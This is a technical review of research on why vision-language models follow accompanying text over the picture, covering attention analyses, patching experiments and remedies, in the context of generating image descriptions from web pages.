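| Image tokens kept | Index in the last layers | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| Selected 10% | 3.46 | 33.70% |
| Random 10% | 3.49 | 30.29% |

Selecting tokens cut the index from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Random removal lowered the index by almost the same amount and reduced accuracy by three points, so the effect on accuracy depended on which tokens remained. If the high index had been holding the model back, such a large shift in the balance of attention should have raised accuracy more.

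Removing image tokens raised the text's share of total attention from roughly 76% to 88%, by the formula above with about 117 text tokens per question. Each remaining image token got more attention, but there were far fewer of them.

Results on other material were similar, except for a more encouraging one on video. On 500 questions from MMBench, an easier test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.4% with all its visual tokens and 72.6% with a selected tenth of them. On videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 61% to 64% when it kept the half of the video tokens that had received the most attention, but fell to 58% when it kept a random half. Removing redundant tokens may therefore help when there are many of them, as in video. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a point or less mean little.

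### On a long page, the text is the larger part

Dilution reduces attention to whichever source has many redundant tokens. In Wu and colleagues' image tests, that source was the picture, which had about 30 times as many tokens as the text for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A long web page usually has more text tokens than picture tokens, though on many pages a model that uses 3,584 tokens for a picture would be an exception. Raw HTML would also add a good deal of repetition to the text. If redundancy dilutes attention, it should dilute attention to the page text. Dilution alone therefore can't explain why a model would summarise a long page instead of describing its picture.

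A picture can still lose attention on a long page, for the simpler reason that it competes with more text. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) states this as a theorem about the text a model writes. The number of visual tokens is fixed, so there is an upper limit, $\beta$, on the attention they can attract before the softmax turns scores into shares. If each text token attracts at least a small amount $\mu$ on average, then with $t$ text tokens the picture's share $\Omega_V$ obeys

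$$\Omega_V(t) \leq \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

If $\beta$ is 500 times $\mu$, the picture can get at most 50% of the attention beside 500 text tokens, 20% beside 2,000 and about 5% beside 10,000. Text the model writes counts the same as text a developer supplies, so this limit falls as an answer grows longer. The 2024 paper on language priors found that attention to the image fell during open-ended answers. A long description could therefore drift away from its picture even without a web page.

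However, the limit applies only if the condition on $\mu$ holds, and a model that gave almost no attention to irrelevant text would not meet that condition. It is also unclear how much a low share of attention affects the output. In the compression test, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy even though the picture's total share fell.

Text can also draw more total attention than the image when there are more image tokens. *Look on Demand* (2026) checked whether the attention pattern it had found depended on how Qwen models compress visual tokens. In this check, visual tokens far outnumbered text tokens but drew most of the total attention only in the early layers. In deeper layers, text tokens drew more. The number of tokens can't explain this, so text tokens must have attracted more attention for some other reason.

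*MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *When Language Overrules*, proposes that text may get more attention because the queries come from a language model that learned mostly from text, so they may match the keys of text tokens better than those of image tokens. The team found that the two kinds of keys do lie far apart. On MMBench, a measure of the distance between them was 0.94 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.57 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.76 in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the distance between two samples of the same kind of token was never more than 0.04.

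This explanation does not depend on the number of tokens, so it could apply to a long page. But the distance between two groups of keys does not show which group the queries match better, because two distant groups can match the queries equally well. The published distances are consistent with an advantage for text, but comparing query–key scores directly would be better evidence.

### Finding heads that influence the choice

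Researchers can test whether a component matters by changing it and seeing how the answer changes. Pan and colleagues did this with activation patching, which copies the output of one part of a model from one run into another.

They ran each calibration item three times: with the picture, the contradicting text and the question; with the picture and question; and with the text and question. In the runs with a single source, they stored the output of every attention head at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They then repeated the run with both sources but replaced one head's output with a stored one. For each run, they measured how strongly the model favoured the picture's answer $y^v$ over the text's answer $y^t$:

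$$\Delta = \log p(y^v) - \log p(y^t)$$

A positive margin favours the picture and a negative one favours the text. Suppose the margin is −1.0 with both sources present. Replacing one head's output with the one from the picture-only run moves the margin to −0.4, a shift of 0.6 towards the picture. Using the output from the text-only run instead moves it to −1.3, a shift of 0.3 towards the text. (These numbers are made up.) With $C_V$ and $C_T$ as the two shifts, the head's score is

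$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\max(0, C_V),\ \max(0, C_T))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the calibration items. This item would contribute 0.3. Taking the smaller shift ensures that a head gets a high score only if it can move the answer in both directions.

Pan and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads arbitration heads. They used the top 30 out of more than 1,000 in each model and found them using ten items. The same heads stood out with as few as three.

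They then tested whether changing these heads' attention was enough to control the answer. In the chosen heads, they raised the attention scores of tokens from one source and lowered those of the other. The change was drastic. In the strongest head, they added nearly 30 to one source's scores and subtracted the same from the other's. Because the softmax works with exponentials, this practically hides the second source from that head. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MC², the set of everyday scenes with contradicting texts:

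| Heads steered | Picture's answer, steered towards picture | Text's answer, steered towards text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 42.20% |
| 30 random heads | 47.50% | 44.55% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.75% | 50.55% |
| 30 lowest-scoring heads | 47.20% | 42.40% |
| All heads | 77.10% | 86.70% |
| 30 arbitration heads | 79.50% | 86.75% |

Steering 30 random heads did almost nothing, while steering the 30 chosen heads worked at least as well as steering all heads. Steering random heads from the same layers had a modest effect, so layer explains some of the result but not most of it. This is much better evidence than a high attention share, because Pan and colleagues changed the heads and saw the answers change.

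The experiment also shows that the model could usually have given the answer shown in the picture. The contradicting text had cut the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that matched the picture from 85.40% to 47.25%, and steering raised it back to 79.50% with the text still in the input. The model must therefore have taken in the relevant visual information in many of the cases where it followed the text.

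*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about conflicts between a picture and a model's general knowledge. It found that models encoded the visual information clearly even when their answers followed the language bias. Replacing the internal states for the whole input sequence changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the visual answer to the one that general knowledge favoured.

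### Heads that work against each other

Other patching experiments suggest that the choice between sources depends on several kinds of heads. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that assume something false about a picture, such as that it shows an object that isn't there. For each picture, they ran the model once with the false question and once with a neutral one, then copied head outputs from the neutral run into the false-question run. A head had been promoting the false answer if this made that answer less likely, and resisting it if this made it more likely.

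All five open models had both promoting and resisting heads. The combined effect of the promoting heads was on average 1.51 times that of the resisting heads, and it was spread over more heads. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of all resistance, and the five strongest promoting heads for 14.0% of all promotion.

Jiang and colleagues then switched heads off while the models generated their answers. Without the main promoting heads, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the false premise in 22.43% of cases instead of 44.39%, and InternVL3-8B in 42.87% instead of 69.03%. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was smaller, from 28.83% to 22.50%. Switching off random heads changed little, and switching off resisting heads made the errors more common. The promoting heads evidently contribute to the problem, but many errors remained without them. The false text was also part of the question, and it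 is more reasonable for a model to rely on the question than on an article beside a picture.

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) is closer to the case of a user who asks about the picture and not the text. The researchers gave models an image with a mismatched caption and specified which of the two to report. When they amplified the output of individual attention heads, some, which they call router heads, strengthened the answer from whichever source the instruction had named. Others strengthened only the image's answer or only the caption's, regardless of the instruction.

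This may explain why models summarise the text. If a long article strongly activates the heads that promote text, the router heads may be too weak to make the model follow a request to describe the picture. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments compare two short answers that the researchers know in advance, and a head that affects whether the model answers "running" or "standing still" may not affect whether it writes a description or a summary.

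Patching could be adapted to study the choice between describing and summarising, though. An experimenter could take a page whose text agrees with its photograph and prepare two possible openings for the model's output, one that begins a description of the photograph and one that begins a summary of the article. The margin would compare the probabilities of these openings. Patching in head outputs from a picture-only run would show which heads favour describing, and steering those heads would test whether the model then describes the picture more often. These heads could also be compared with the ones that Pan and colleagues found to see whether they are the same.

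### Recognising the evidence and still answering wrongly

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models a series of questions to find the point at which they go wrong. The models have to fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A language model without the picture would probably guess volleyball, because that is what people usually play on beaches.

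They divide the task into four stages:

1. Identifying the evidence: is soccer being played in the image?
2. Identifying the relations: are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Rejecting misleading relations: are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?
4. Deciding: which word completes the caption?

These stages describe what the task requires. Fang and colleagues don't claim that a model goes through them internally in this order, and they test the stages by asking ordinary questions rather than measuring activations.

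They looked only at items that the model got wrong without the picture. They call an item biased if the model kept its wrong word after receiving the picture, and unbiased if the picture led it to the right word. The table gives accuracy at the first three stages.

| Model | Evidence, biased cases | Relations, biased cases | Rejection, biased cases | Rejection, unbiased cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
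| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% | 87.5% | 16.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% | 88.6% | 25.0% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 29.7% | 61.1% |

Gemma 3 4B identified the evidence in 92.9% of the biased cases but rejected the misleading relation in only 16.1%. For example, it could recognise that soccer was being played without ruling out that the women were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model has to exclude plausible alternatives as well as connect words with things in the picture.

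A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this pattern more simply. The correct answer is "yes" at the first two stages and "no" at the third, so a model with this tendency would do well on evidence and relations and badly on rejection, whether or not it had understood the picture. The 92.9% may therefore overstate how well Gemma recognised the evidence. The same tendency can't easily explain the gap between biased and unbiased cases, since the model answered the same kinds of question in both. That gap averaged 33.7 percentage points at the rejection stage and about ten at each of the earlier stages.

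When a model passed all three stages, it usually completed the caption correctly. Fang and colleagues split these cases by how strongly the model preferred its text-only guess to the right word. Accuracy was between 92.6% and 98.3% when the preference was weaker, and between 89.9% and 95.6% when it was very strong. All five models they tested were less accurate when the preference was very strong, but some of the groups were small. LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B, for example, made one error in 43 cases with a weaker preference and ten in 99 with a very strong one. Language priors seem to override evidence that a model has fully recognised, but only occasionally. More often, the model recognises part of the evidence and fails to reject the alternative.

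Small changes in wording can determine whether a model follows the text or the image. One picture shows a girl smelling a mushroom, and its caption ends with the words "that a woman is holding up to her __". Qwen2.5-VL 7B completed it with "nose", but the correct word was "face". When Fang and colleagues changed "up to her" to "in front of her", the model's preference for "nose" over "face", judged from the text alone, fell from 0.998 to 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model answered "face". They collected 100 such pairs for each model, but chose only pairs in which the new wording weakened the language prior, so the pairs don't show how often rewording has this effect.

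In a caption with a gap, the words before the gap push the model towards a likely continuation. A news article followed by a request for an image description may have a similar effect if the model starts to continue the article. But the request sets a separate task, whereas in Fang and colleagues' test the task is to continue the text. Their results show how a likely word can override the image, but leave open whether a whole article can do so in the same way.

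### Unequal amounts of text and image data

Deng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that starts from training. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text before they receive any images, so a vision-language model has usually been trained on far more text-only examples than examples with images.

Let $N$ be the number of text-only examples and $M$ the number of examples with images. Deng and colleagues assume that training finds the model with the lowest average error over all $N + M$ examples. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows, they prove upper limits on the expected errors, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

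$$\text{error on text} \lesssim \varepsilon_{\text{txt}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

$$\text{error on image data} \lesssim \varepsilon_{\text{mul}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{txt}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{mul}}$ are the lowest errors that this type of model could reach on each kind of data. The cross-modal error $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the largest gap that any version of the model could have between its errors on the two kinds of data.

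Suppose there are nine text-only examples for every example with an image. The cross-modal error then has a weight of 1/10 in the limit for text and 9/10 in the limit for image data, so an error of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the first limit and 0.45 to the second. The weights differ because text makes up 90% of the training objective. A change that helps a little with text and hurts a lot with images can still lower the average error. Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may lead models to favour text over images.

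The theorem does not prove that step, because both formulas give upper limits on error, and a higher limit does not mean a higher error. A model's error on image data could be far below its limit, and the model could do equally well on both kinds of data.

Even a proven difference in error would not show that a model prefers text. The theorem compares errors on two separate sets of examples, whereas text preference concerns a conflict between text and image within a single input. A model that often misreads images might follow the text in such a conflict, but it could also give the wrong visual answer very confidently. The formulas don't describe how a model combines the two sources, and they treat an image example as a whole, although it normally contains text as well.

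The theorem's assumption about training is unrealistic too. It requires training to minimise the average error over all the data at once, but developers usually train the language model first and add images later, often in several stages. LLaVA's developers froze the language model while they trained the matrix that connects it to the vision encoder. No single stage minimises the error over all the data, and later stages can affect the model more than their share of the examples would suggest.

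The idea could still be tested. If it is right, models trained on a larger share of image data should follow text less often, other things being equal. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because the models differ in many other ways. The results so far do show that an imbalance in the data is not enough to produce a preference for text. Claude Sonnet rarely followed the text on Deng and colleagues' own photograph questions, and most of the models Yan and colleagues tested followed the picture, although all of these models presumably learned from much more text than images.

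## Instructions, retraining and attention steering as remedies

Builders can keep the page text as it is and try to change how the model uses it. The easiest way is to tell the model to rely on the picture. Researchers have also altered the calculations a model makes while it answers, and retrained models on examples with misleading text. These methods often worked better than instructions, but most of them need access to the model's weights or internal states, which users of closed models don't have. Nearly all the tests scored short answers to questions where the text and the picture disagree. They therefore mostly show reduced text preference, and it is largely unknown whether the same methods stop models from summarising the text instead of describing the image.

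### Telling the model to use the picture

Deng and colleagues put the sentence "Please focus on the image to answer the question" before each question. When questions about photographs came with corrupted text, this raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 28.69% to 34.27% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.79% to 54.78%. The corrupted text had lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by about 51 points, so the instruction recovered only about a ninth of the loss. On scanned documents, the instruction changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

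They also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model to focus on the text, and it made surprisingly little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio was 16.8% with that instruction and 14.2% when they told it to focus on the image. They suggest that the model may be weak at following instructions about which source to use. The instruction to focus on the image did no harm when the text was helpful. With matching text, both models' accuracy on the photograph questions changed by no more than 0.2 points.

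Pan and colleagues tested newer models and compared more remedies. They put their instruction, "Answer the question based on the image", at the end of the prompt. Besides the sets of contradictory items described earlier, they used two parts of PhD, a test of whether models stick to what a picture shows. In one example, the model is given a photograph of a metal knife and sliced bananas and must say whether the knife is made of metal. PhD-sec adds text that is supposed to be irrelevant, in this case a statement that knives for slicing bananas are typically ceramic. In PhD-icc, the added text contradicts the picture by saying that it features a ceramic knife.

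The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave the picture's answer under each remedy.

| Remedy | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | PhD-sec | PhD-icc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.07% | 47.25% | 66.72% | 69.50% | 64.40% |
| Instruction to use the image | 96.34% | 61.10% | 70.83% | 69.90% | 59.20% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.88% | 41.65% | 63.30% | 75.60% | 69.10% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 95.30% | 53.45% | 70.36% | 72.60% | 69.60% |
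| Steering hidden states | 99.18% | 59.95% | 74.79% | 71.70% | 65.70% |
| Steering attention heads | 100.00% | 79.50% | 81.23% | 73.90% | 70.20% |

On MC², the contradicting text lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 38 points, and the instruction recovered about 14 of them. The other three models gained between 5 and 16 points. On CLASH, no model gained more than 7 points, and InternVL3-8B gained nothing (62.14% without the instruction, 62.06% with it).

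On PhD-icc, the instruction to answer "based on the image" made Qwen3-VL-8B about five points worse. One possible reason is that the misleading text there claims to describe the image, so the model may take it as a report of what the image shows. Pan and colleagues don't test this. If this is the cause, the same problem could arise on web pages, where captions and existing alt text also describe the picture. A builder could then reduce the confusion by clearly labelling the page text as separate from the picture.

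An instruction can also have an effect that its wording doesn't suggest. Lee and colleagues told two models to consider the textual and visual evidence jointly, hoping to make them treat a passage given as text and a passage given as an image more equally. When the image came first, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's image-over-text gap from an almost balanced +1.80 to +71.26. The researchers saw similar instability when the prompt told a model to focus on one source. These were images of text, so the shift towards the image might not help a builder who wants a picture described, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt on each model before relying on it.

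### Step-by-step reasoning

Pan and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step before giving a short answer, without telling them which source to trust. On the coloured shapes of MMCD, this prompt cut Qwen3-VL-8B's share of picture answers from 93.07% to 37.88% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 6.88% to 79.14%. On PhD-sec, however, Qwen3-VL-8B did better with this prompt than with any other remedy.

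LLaVA-OneVision-7B hardly changed on any set, evidently because it didn't write out any reasoning. On MC², its output averaged about 2.5 tokens with or without the reasoning prompt. With the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 130 tokens instead of three and took 4.9 seconds per question instead of 0.2.

Anyone can ask a closed model to reason step by step, but these results don't support it as a general remedy. A model that writes out both sources still has to choose between them, and without guidance it may choose either. When the task is to describe an image, reasoning that begins by restating the article also gives the model more text about the article to draw on. This could lead to more summaries, though nobody seems to have tested it. Pan and colleagues also give no scores for reasoning with matching text, so its effect when the text is useful is unknown.

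### Contrastive decoding and steering

Visual contrastive decoding compares what the model would write after seeing the real picture with what it would write after seeing a very noisy copy. Words that are just as likely with the noisy copy probably come from the text or from general knowledge, so the method lowers their scores relative to words that depend on the picture. With the settings Pan and colleagues used, the new score of each possible next token is

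$$\ell = 2\,\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{noisy}}$$

In a made-up example, "running" scores 3.0 with the real picture and 1.0 with the noisy one, while "standing" scores 3.5 with both. Normally the model would write "standing", but the correction raises "running" to 5.0 and leaves "standing" at 3.5. To keep out nonsense, the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability given the real picture.

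Contrastive decoding raised the share of picture answers for all four models on MMCD, MC², CLASH and CorrelationQA, though often by only a few points. It was more consistent than the instruction, which lowered the share in two cases. It was also slower because the model has to process two pictures; Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 2.1 seconds per question instead of 0.4.

Steering changes the model's internal processing. On both MC² and CLASH, steering Pan and colleagues' 30 arbitration heads towards the picture produced more answers based on the picture than any other remedy in all four models. It added only about 0.04 seconds per question for Qwen3-VL-8B, but slowed two of the other models more.

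They compared this with an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The strength of the added vector has to be chosen carefully. On CLASH, the method cut the share of InternVL3-8B's answers that matched the text from 32.74% to 10.47%, but the share that matched the picture also fell, from 62.14% to 47.63%. At least 41.9% of its answers therefore matched neither source.

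These remedies can also make a model less likely to use correct text. On CorrelationQA, the set in which the text is right, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the text's answer on 51.19% of the items without any remedy. Contrastive decoding lowered this to 47.04%, the instruction to use the image to 35.04%, and steering the attention heads towards the picture to 9.91%. Steering reduced the model's reliance on text as intended, but a model that can hardly use correct text is a poor choice for describing a product from its listing.

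To limit this cost, Pan and colleagues also tried adapting the strength of the steering to each item. They ran the model once with only the picture and once with only the text, then measured the similarity $s$ between the two sets of next-token scores. The strength is

$$\alpha = 50\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.801 - s}{0.05}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.70 gives a strength of about 44, and a similarity of 0.90 gives about 6. The threshold of 0.801 correctly classified 83% of the conflicting pairs and 74% of the matching ones in the sample they used to choose it. On mixtures of the two kinds, adaptive steering kept most of the benefit of matching text while following the picture more often when the sources disagreed.

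This adaptation could be a drawback for image descriptions. If adaptive steering worked as intended, it would be almost off when an article agrees with its photograph, but the model may summarise the article anyway. Constant full-strength steering would still act on such a page, but it could remove the names and details that make the page text worth supplying. Steering and contrastive decoding are mainly options for developers who run an open model themselves, because ordinary commercial interfaces don't let users change attention scores or recalculate the scores of all possible next tokens.

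### Fine-tuning on misleading text

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than instructions in Deng and colleagues' experiments. They used only 1,000 examples, divided equally among five kinds:

- questions with text and no picture,
- questions with a picture and no added text,
- questions with a picture and matching text,
- questions with a picture and corrupted text,
- questions with a picture and irrelevant text.

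They trained the models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives accuracy on photograph questions that were not in the training set.

| Model | Picture alone | Matching text | Corrupted text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79.45% | 92.32% | 28.69% | 79.43% |
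| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77.48% | 87.56% | 71.25% | 77.32% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 85.51% | 92.76% | 50.79% | 83.70% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84.18% | 87.01% | 82.72% | 84.00% |

Corrupted text now lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by less than two points. With matching text, both models were about five points less accurate than before, but the text still helped them. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was ten points more accurate with matching text than with the picture alone.

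Fine-tuning lowered accuracy with matching text more on some material the models hadn't trained on. On scanned documents, it raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text from 10.00% to 42.80%, but lowered its accuracy with matching text from 90.80% to 75.50%. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 27 points with corrupted text and lost only two with matching text. On maths problems, the gains with corrupted text were smaller, about four points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 11 for Qwen2-VL-7B. On the brand-recognition task, which is more relevant to web pages, fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 70.16% to 87.40% when unrelated Wikipedia text replaced the page's own text, compared with 77.80% when Deng and colleagues only added an instruction.

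When Deng and colleagues left out the text-only examples but kept the total number of examples the same, LLaVA-NeXT-7B tended to reject text whether it was right or wrong. This is probably because the picture is enough to answer every question that comes with one, so a model can do well in training by ignoring the text. It can't answer text-only questions that way. When training included them, the fine-tuned model followed matching text about 40 points more often than corrupted text, whereas the original model had followed both about equally.

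*MoGround* (2026) uses a similar approach with harder examples. For each multiple-choice question about a picture, a language model writes a caption that supports a wrong option but describes the rest of the scene accurately. These captions should teach a model to check individual details against the picture, but they don't train it to describe a picture that comes with a long article. Deng and colleagues' examples don't either, because the correct answer to most of their photograph questions is a word or phrase. To train a model not to summarise the text, a developer would need examples that pair a picture with a whole page of text that agrees with it, and where the correct output is a description of the picture.

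### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the model's probability of producing the better output relative to the worse one. Preference training suits tasks like writing alt text, where picking the better of two texts is easier than writing a perfect one.

Lee and colleagues compared it with other remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same set-up as in their experiments on order. A gap closer to zero therefore means that the model treats text and image more equally.

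| Remedy | Gap with image first, before → after | Gap with text first, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider both | −68.97 → −17.54 | +73.82 → +45.69 |
| Fine-tuning | −68.97 → −67.07 | +73.82 → +52.04 |
| DPO | −68.89 → −88.08 | +68.47 → +65.57 |
| Steering hidden states, strongest setting | −38.64 → −86.96 | +77.77 → +60.00 |

(The starting values for steering differ because Lee and colleagues measured it on a subset of the items.)

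They conclude that fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, since DPO and steering only moved the model towards the text in both orders. But for this model, the instruction brought both gaps closer to zero than fine-tuning did. The case for fine-tuning depends on two other results. The instruction failed with GPT-5.4, which they did not fine-tune, and fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-VL-7B follow misleading images less often (83.26% instead of 92.89%) and reliable ones slightly more often (83.93% instead of 80.36%).

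The comparison is also weak evidence about DPO and steering in general. In every DPO pair, a misleading image supported the worse answer, so the training rewarded the model for relying less on images. The steering vectors pushed the model towards following the text. Neither method was designed to balance image and text, and a developer could favour the image by preparing opposite pairs or reversing the vectors.

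*MCM-DPO* applies preference training to alt text, using posts from Twitter and Pinterest as the surrounding text. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on about 202,000 images with their posts and user-written alt text, then trained it on about 18,000 preference examples. Each example has a picture, a post and an alt text, plus a worse version of each. The worse alt text comes from Google's Gemini, the worse picture is a noisy copy, and the worse post belongs to a different picture.

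Ordinary DPO would compare only the two alt texts. *MCM-DPO* also compares the same alt text under different inputs. For the post, the training objective is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(m, c, y) - r(m, c', y)\big)$$

where $c'$ is the wrong post and $r$ measures how much more likely the trained model makes the alt text than the model it started from. The loss is small when the alt text has become more likely with the right post than with the wrong one, so the model learns to use the post. The same comparison with a noisy picture teaches it to use the picture. Replacing one, two or all three of the elements gives seven comparisons, and the full method combines them all.

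The comparison between clean and noisy pictures is the part of the method most likely to discourage summaries. Noise that hides what a description refers to should make that description less likely, but it would barely change the likelihood of a summary of the post. This is only an inference from the method, because the researchers did not count how often outputs repeated or summarised the post.

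They scored the outputs by similarity to the users' own alt text. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, the results were:

| Training | Pinterest | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.32 | 20.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.63 | 33.83 |
| Fine-tuning and ordinary DPO | 32.71 | 35.32 |
| Fine-tuning and MCM-DPO | 39.54 | 36.32 |

On the Twitter data, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Human judges preferred MCM-DPO's output to ordinary DPO's in 39% of cases and preferred ordinary DPO's in 10%, so MCM-DPO's advantage isn't only an effect of the automatic score.

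It is less clear how much the comparison between posts contributed. The researchers call it crucial because the Pinterest score dropped to 33.60 when they removed it together with the comparisons that change two elements. But the score was higher, at 37.46, when they also removed the other two comparisons that change only one element, which is hard to explain if the comparison between posts is crucial.

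One drawback of the training data is that the researchers replaced people's names with a placeholder, so the model could not learn to take names from a post, although names can help a blind reader. Developers can keep names in their own data. Anyone who can run an open model can try fine-tuning and preference training, but users of a closed model can try them only if the vendor offers training as a service.

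### Tests with open-ended descriptions

Contrastive decoding helped every model in Pan and colleagues' short-answer tests of conflict, but it can make long descriptions less accurate. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) asked three open models to describe 500 photographs in detail, without any page text, and measured the share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't there. Contrastive decoding raised this share from 55.2% to 57.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 55.6% to 60.8% in InstructBLIP and from 33.0% to 41.6% in LLaVA-NeXT. On AMBER, another test of free descriptions, it reduced invention in the first two models but increased it in LLaVA-NeXT.

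Fazli and colleagues propose a different remedy. They save the model's hidden state $c$ at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to write, and mix a little of it into the state $h$ at each later step:

$$\tilde{h} = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,c$$

The saved state tends to be closer to words for objects that are in the picture. The version that adjusts $\alpha$ at each step lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects to 34.0%, 32.2% and 26.4% in the three models. But if the prompt contained an article, the saved state would reflect the article too. If the model was about to summarise the article, mixing that state back in might keep it doing so. Like contrastive decoding, the method requires access to the model's internals.

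Training LLaVA-1.6 with MCM-DPO on general preference data also reduced invented details in free descriptions. The share of AMBER descriptions with an invented detail fell from 48.6% to 27.9%, and the descriptions covered as much of the picture as before. This test had no surrounding text either.

Some experiments combine free descriptions with added text. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* has the most encouraging results for instructions. It tested 11 open models on images with mismatched captions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reported the requested source almost every time, but many smaller models were unreliable, and InstructBLIP-7B reported the wrong source more often than the right one. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers that separate image from caption, three of the best models still reported the image accurately, but their accuracy in reporting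 the caption fell to about chance.

Clearly asking for a description of the picture therefore seems to work well with some larger models, at least when the accompanying text is a one-sentence caption. This task is easier than describing a news photograph beside its article, because the caption is too short to summarise and the scene it describes has almost nothing in common with the one in the picture.

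*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) has models describe scientific figures whose captions are about 70% correct but contain two or three false claims, such as numbers that are off by 20–40%. For each false claim, a second model judges whether the description follows the figure or the caption. The score leaves out any false claim that the description doesn't mention. A model could therefore avoid a bad score by summarising only the true parts of the caption, so anyone using this test to study summaries would also have to check whether the output describes the figure.

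*The Cost of Context* (2026) compares instructions on another open-ended task, in which models write a short story about the working day of a person in a picture, with retrieved text as context. The default instruction is to refer to the context to describe the image accurately. The alternative gives the picture priority when the two conflict and treats the text as supporting context only. That wording would suit a description tool better than "focus on the image", because it gives the text a role instead of telling the model to ignore it. But it only tells the model what to do when the text and picture conflict, and a model can summarise the text even when they don't.

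*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) corrects a bias towards text in a model's last layers while the model writes. Its examples include free descriptions by InstructBLIP, but in one of them the correction only changed "a city street" to "a busy street".

For whole web pages, the closest evidence on instructions still comes from Kumar and colleagues, who gave GPT-4V a strict prompt that worked only partly in their published example. They report no comparison with a looser prompt on the same pages, so it isn't clear how much the instruction helped.

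## Selecting and restructuring page text before the model sees it

Developers who use a closed model can choose what text it receives, even though they can't retrain it or steer its attention. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel did this after GPT-4V summarised web pages during development. Their pipeline turns the page text into a list of words for things in the image, and GPT-4V writes the final description from the image and this list. Blind participants mostly preferred these descriptions to ones made from the image alone. The researchers did not test the pipeline's steps separately, so it is unclear which of them prevents summaries.

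### Collecting and scoring the text

When a user clicks an image, the browser extension collects the page's title and address, the image's existing alt text, and the text of all paragraphs, headings, links and spans (short stretches of text within a line). This removes the markup, so the model has no HTML to repeat, but it may also lose useful text. The elements Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel name do not include figcaption, which HTML provides for captions, or list items, which shops often use for product details. The extension would miss such text unless the page's author had also wrapped it in a paragraph or span.

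Each piece of text then gets a relevance score:

$$R = 0.55\,P + 0.10\,L + 0.35\,S$$

Here $P$ is proximity to the image, $L$ is layout and $S$ is similarity in content. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel chose the weights by trial and error. The layout value is 0.9 for text to the left or right of the image and 0.8 for text above or below it. Text at the side scores higher because it is rarer but more likely to give details of the picture, as on a shopping page. The difference changes the total by only 0.01, so it does little more than break ties.

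The similarity comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million images with text from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training brought the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart. The similarity of an image with vector $u$ and a text with vector $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

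A sentence that names things in the photograph should therefore score higher than a link to the privacy policy. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, so only the beginning of a long paragraph affects its score.

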